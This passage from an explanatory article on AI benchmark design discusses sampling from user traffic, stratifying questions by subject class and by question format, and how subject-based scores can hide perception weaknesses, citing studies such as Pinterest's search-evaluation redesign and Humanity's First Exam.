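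The researchers can keep the benchmark current by repeating the process as usage changes. But if a model's score rises from one edition to the next, it may be because the requests got easier. The benchmark has fewer tasks (129) than categories (171), so it can match the overall mix of requests but can't measure most categories well.

Sampling from traffic also brings in repetition. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company whose staff send about 100,000 queries a month, many of them from templates with a few details changed. Random sampling preserved the real mix of requests but included many near-duplicates, while methods that favoured variety distorted that mix.

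A traffic sample contains few rare cases, so evaluators who want more of them have to select them separately. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, has a proportional sample of messages and a separate group of 373 chosen because answering them depends on memory of earlier conversations. *RealCompanion* calculates rates for the traffic only from the proportional sample. A rate calculated from both groups together would not describe either the ordinary messages or the difficult ones.

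### Pinterest's choice of groups

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, compared several ways to group search queries when it redesigned its tests of search quality. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that topics from BERTopic, a program that clusters texts by their embeddings, reduced variance the most. But the company chose an in-house model that assigns queries to interests such as beauty, art and women's fashion, because it was easier to connect to existing systems and use on a large scale.

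Wang and colleagues do not say how much more BERTopic would have reduced the variance than the system they adopted. That system has much in common with a subject scheme, since it sorts queries into interests. Within each interest, they grouped queries by how often people made them, which is similar to sampling common and rare entities within subject classes.

With 2,000 queries, the new design lowered the estimated standard deviation from 0.184 to 0.096, a 48% reduction, and the variance by about 73%. (The paper gives the reduction in standard deviation as 52%, which is the share that remained.) The new design and a larger sample together reduced the smallest change that Pinterest could reliably detect from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less.

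An evaluator who marks answers right or wrong should expect a much smaller gain. Pinterest's score for each query averages the relevance of 25 search results, which removes much of the random variation within a group. The score for a single right-or-wrong answer varies far more, even when every question in a class is equally difficult. In the earlier example with three groups of subjects, stratification reduced the variance by only 12%.

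### A weakness that is not about a subject

Subject classes can miss the reason models fail a question. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The errors models make on these questions do not come from a lack of knowledge about a subject such as ceramics or lighting.

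Across 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, and a second model attributed 72% to visual perception.

These percentages do not describe everyday use, because the makers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 58% of the questions include images. But the large share of image questions does not fully explain the result. If perception errors occurred only on questions with images, models failed those at least 1.9 times as often as text-only questions.

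More reasoning also helped much less on vision tasks than on mathematical and algorithmic ones. When the researchers switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its reliability fell by 3.1 percentage points on vision tasks and by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. Reliability here means answering all four variants correctly in each of four attempts.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a larger gap on visual tasks such as counting connected shapes. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models may do much better, but the result supports the view that models strong in many academic subjects can be weak at perception.

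Scores by subject class could completely hide a weakness of this kind. If a model answers 95% of text questions and 75% of image questions correctly, and 10% of the questions in every class are image questions, its expected score is 93% in every class. If half the anatomy questions were image questions, its expected score in anatomy would be 85%, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it knew little anatomy.

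Dividing the same questions by format would make the problem easy to detect, because with 900 text questions and 100 image questions, the 20-point gap would be more than four times its standard error.

The skill categories in *Humanity's First Exam* also have gaps. The paper started with failures that people had shared on social media, expanded them into a pilot set of 500 questions and clustered these into 23 skills, so a failure that nobody had noticed or found amusing was less likely to get a category. Three of the 23 skills had no questions left after quality checks.

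### The case for a published scheme

The strongest reason to use a published scheme is that its editors chose the classes without seeing the evaluation's questions or any model's answers, so a class can turn out to contain no questions. Evaluators also cannot redraw the classes after seeing the results to make a model look better or worse.

| Source of the groups | What can show up as missing | What stays hidden |
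|---|---|---|
| Published subject scheme | Any listed subject | Unlisted subjects, skills and question formats |
| Concepts inside a model | Concepts in the autoencoder's dictionary | Subjects the model does not represent |
| A benchmark's own questions | Nothing outside the benchmark | Every subject and skill without a question |
| A collection of documents | Topics in the collection | Topics without documents |
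| User traffic | Requests that users make | Needs that people do not bring to the system |

Researchers disagree about whether groups of questions should be independent of the system under test. Klearman and colleagues recommend independence so that the groups do not favour one system. Bohacek and colleagues prefer groups based on the tested model's own concepts, because groups from an outside embedding model may not match anything the tested model represents. A developer trying to understand one model's errors can learn from its internal concepts, but anyone comparing several models needs the same groups for all of them.

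The choice of groups also affects what counts as good coverage. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage as the share of a sparse autoencoder's relevant concepts that the data activate. It proves that the autoencoder measures this coverage exactly, while clusters of embeddings only approximate it. The proof does not show that these concepts are the right ones for an evaluation.

Published schemes also make it easier to compare results over time, because an evaluator can test models in 2026 and 2028 with the same edition of the mathematics scheme. But clusters may change whenever someone adds questions or replaces the embedding model. When Bohacek and colleagues replaced Llama's dictionary with one from Gemma, they got similar themes, but the individual concepts did not match one to one.

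This advantage depends partly on how researchers use clusters. They could publish a fixed set and assign each new question to the nearest cluster, as Zeng and colleagues did with the questions they had held back. The clusters would then be as stable as a library scheme, and would go out of date in the same way.

Published schemes are revised slowly and lack some subjects, but an evaluator can add classes for new fields. They also don't separate questions by skill or format, which is harder to fix because subdividing a class for coffee mugs will not produce a class for counting. Evaluators need a second way of dividing the questions to cover skills and formats.

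### Crossing subjects with kinds of question

To divide questions by both subject and kind, an evaluator makes a grid with subject classes as rows and kinds of question as columns, then decides how many questions to put in each cell. For example, 50 classes and four kinds of question (recall or reasoning, each with text or an image) make 200 cells. Ten questions per cell come to 2,000.

| Result reported for | Questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
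|---|---|---|
| One cell | 10 | 16 points |
| One subject class | 40 | 8 points |
| One kind of question | 500 | 2.2 points |

The individual cells are too small to interpret, but the grid makes comparisons between whole classes, and between kinds of question, fairer. Every class has the same mix of recall, reasoning, text and images, so a low score in anatomy cannot result simply from a larger share of image questions. Every kind of question also covers the same subjects.

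The grid can also show whether a model's weakness on image questions is connected to its weakness in sparse classes. If 25 of the classes are sparse and 25 are well documented, the evaluator can compare the gap between text and image questions in the two groups. A similar gap in both would suggest a general problem with perception. A much larger gap in the sparse classes might mean that the model lacks the knowledge to interpret specialised images, such as photographs of moss spores. Detecting a difference between the two gaps takes many questions. Even with 500 text and 500 image questions in each group, the evaluation would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 13 points or more.

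Crossing two ways of dividing questions can also make an overall estimate more precise. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) compared ways to choose texts for scoring. Dividing the texts by both predicted score and length, with three levels of each, tended to reduce variance more than dividing them by either alone.

Each further division multiplies the number of cells. *CoEval* (2026) describes a system that generates questions for every combination of attributes such as topic, type of reasoning and difficulty. With N questions and S combinations, it guarantees each combination at least N/S questions, rounded down. Crossing the 63 top-level branches of mathematics with five types of reasoning and three levels of difficulty makes 945 combinations, so with 900 questions no combination is guaranteed a question, and with 2,000 each is guaranteed at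 least two.

It therefore makes sense to fix only one or two divisions before writing the questions and to use the others as labels afterwards. An evaluator could draw subjects from a published scheme, set the mix of question formats for each subject, and cluster the drafts to find near-duplicates or neglected topics. After the test, the evaluator could use a skill tree or a model's internal concepts to look for explanations of the errors. The evaluator would need new questions to test those explanations, because they would come from the same answers they were meant to explain.
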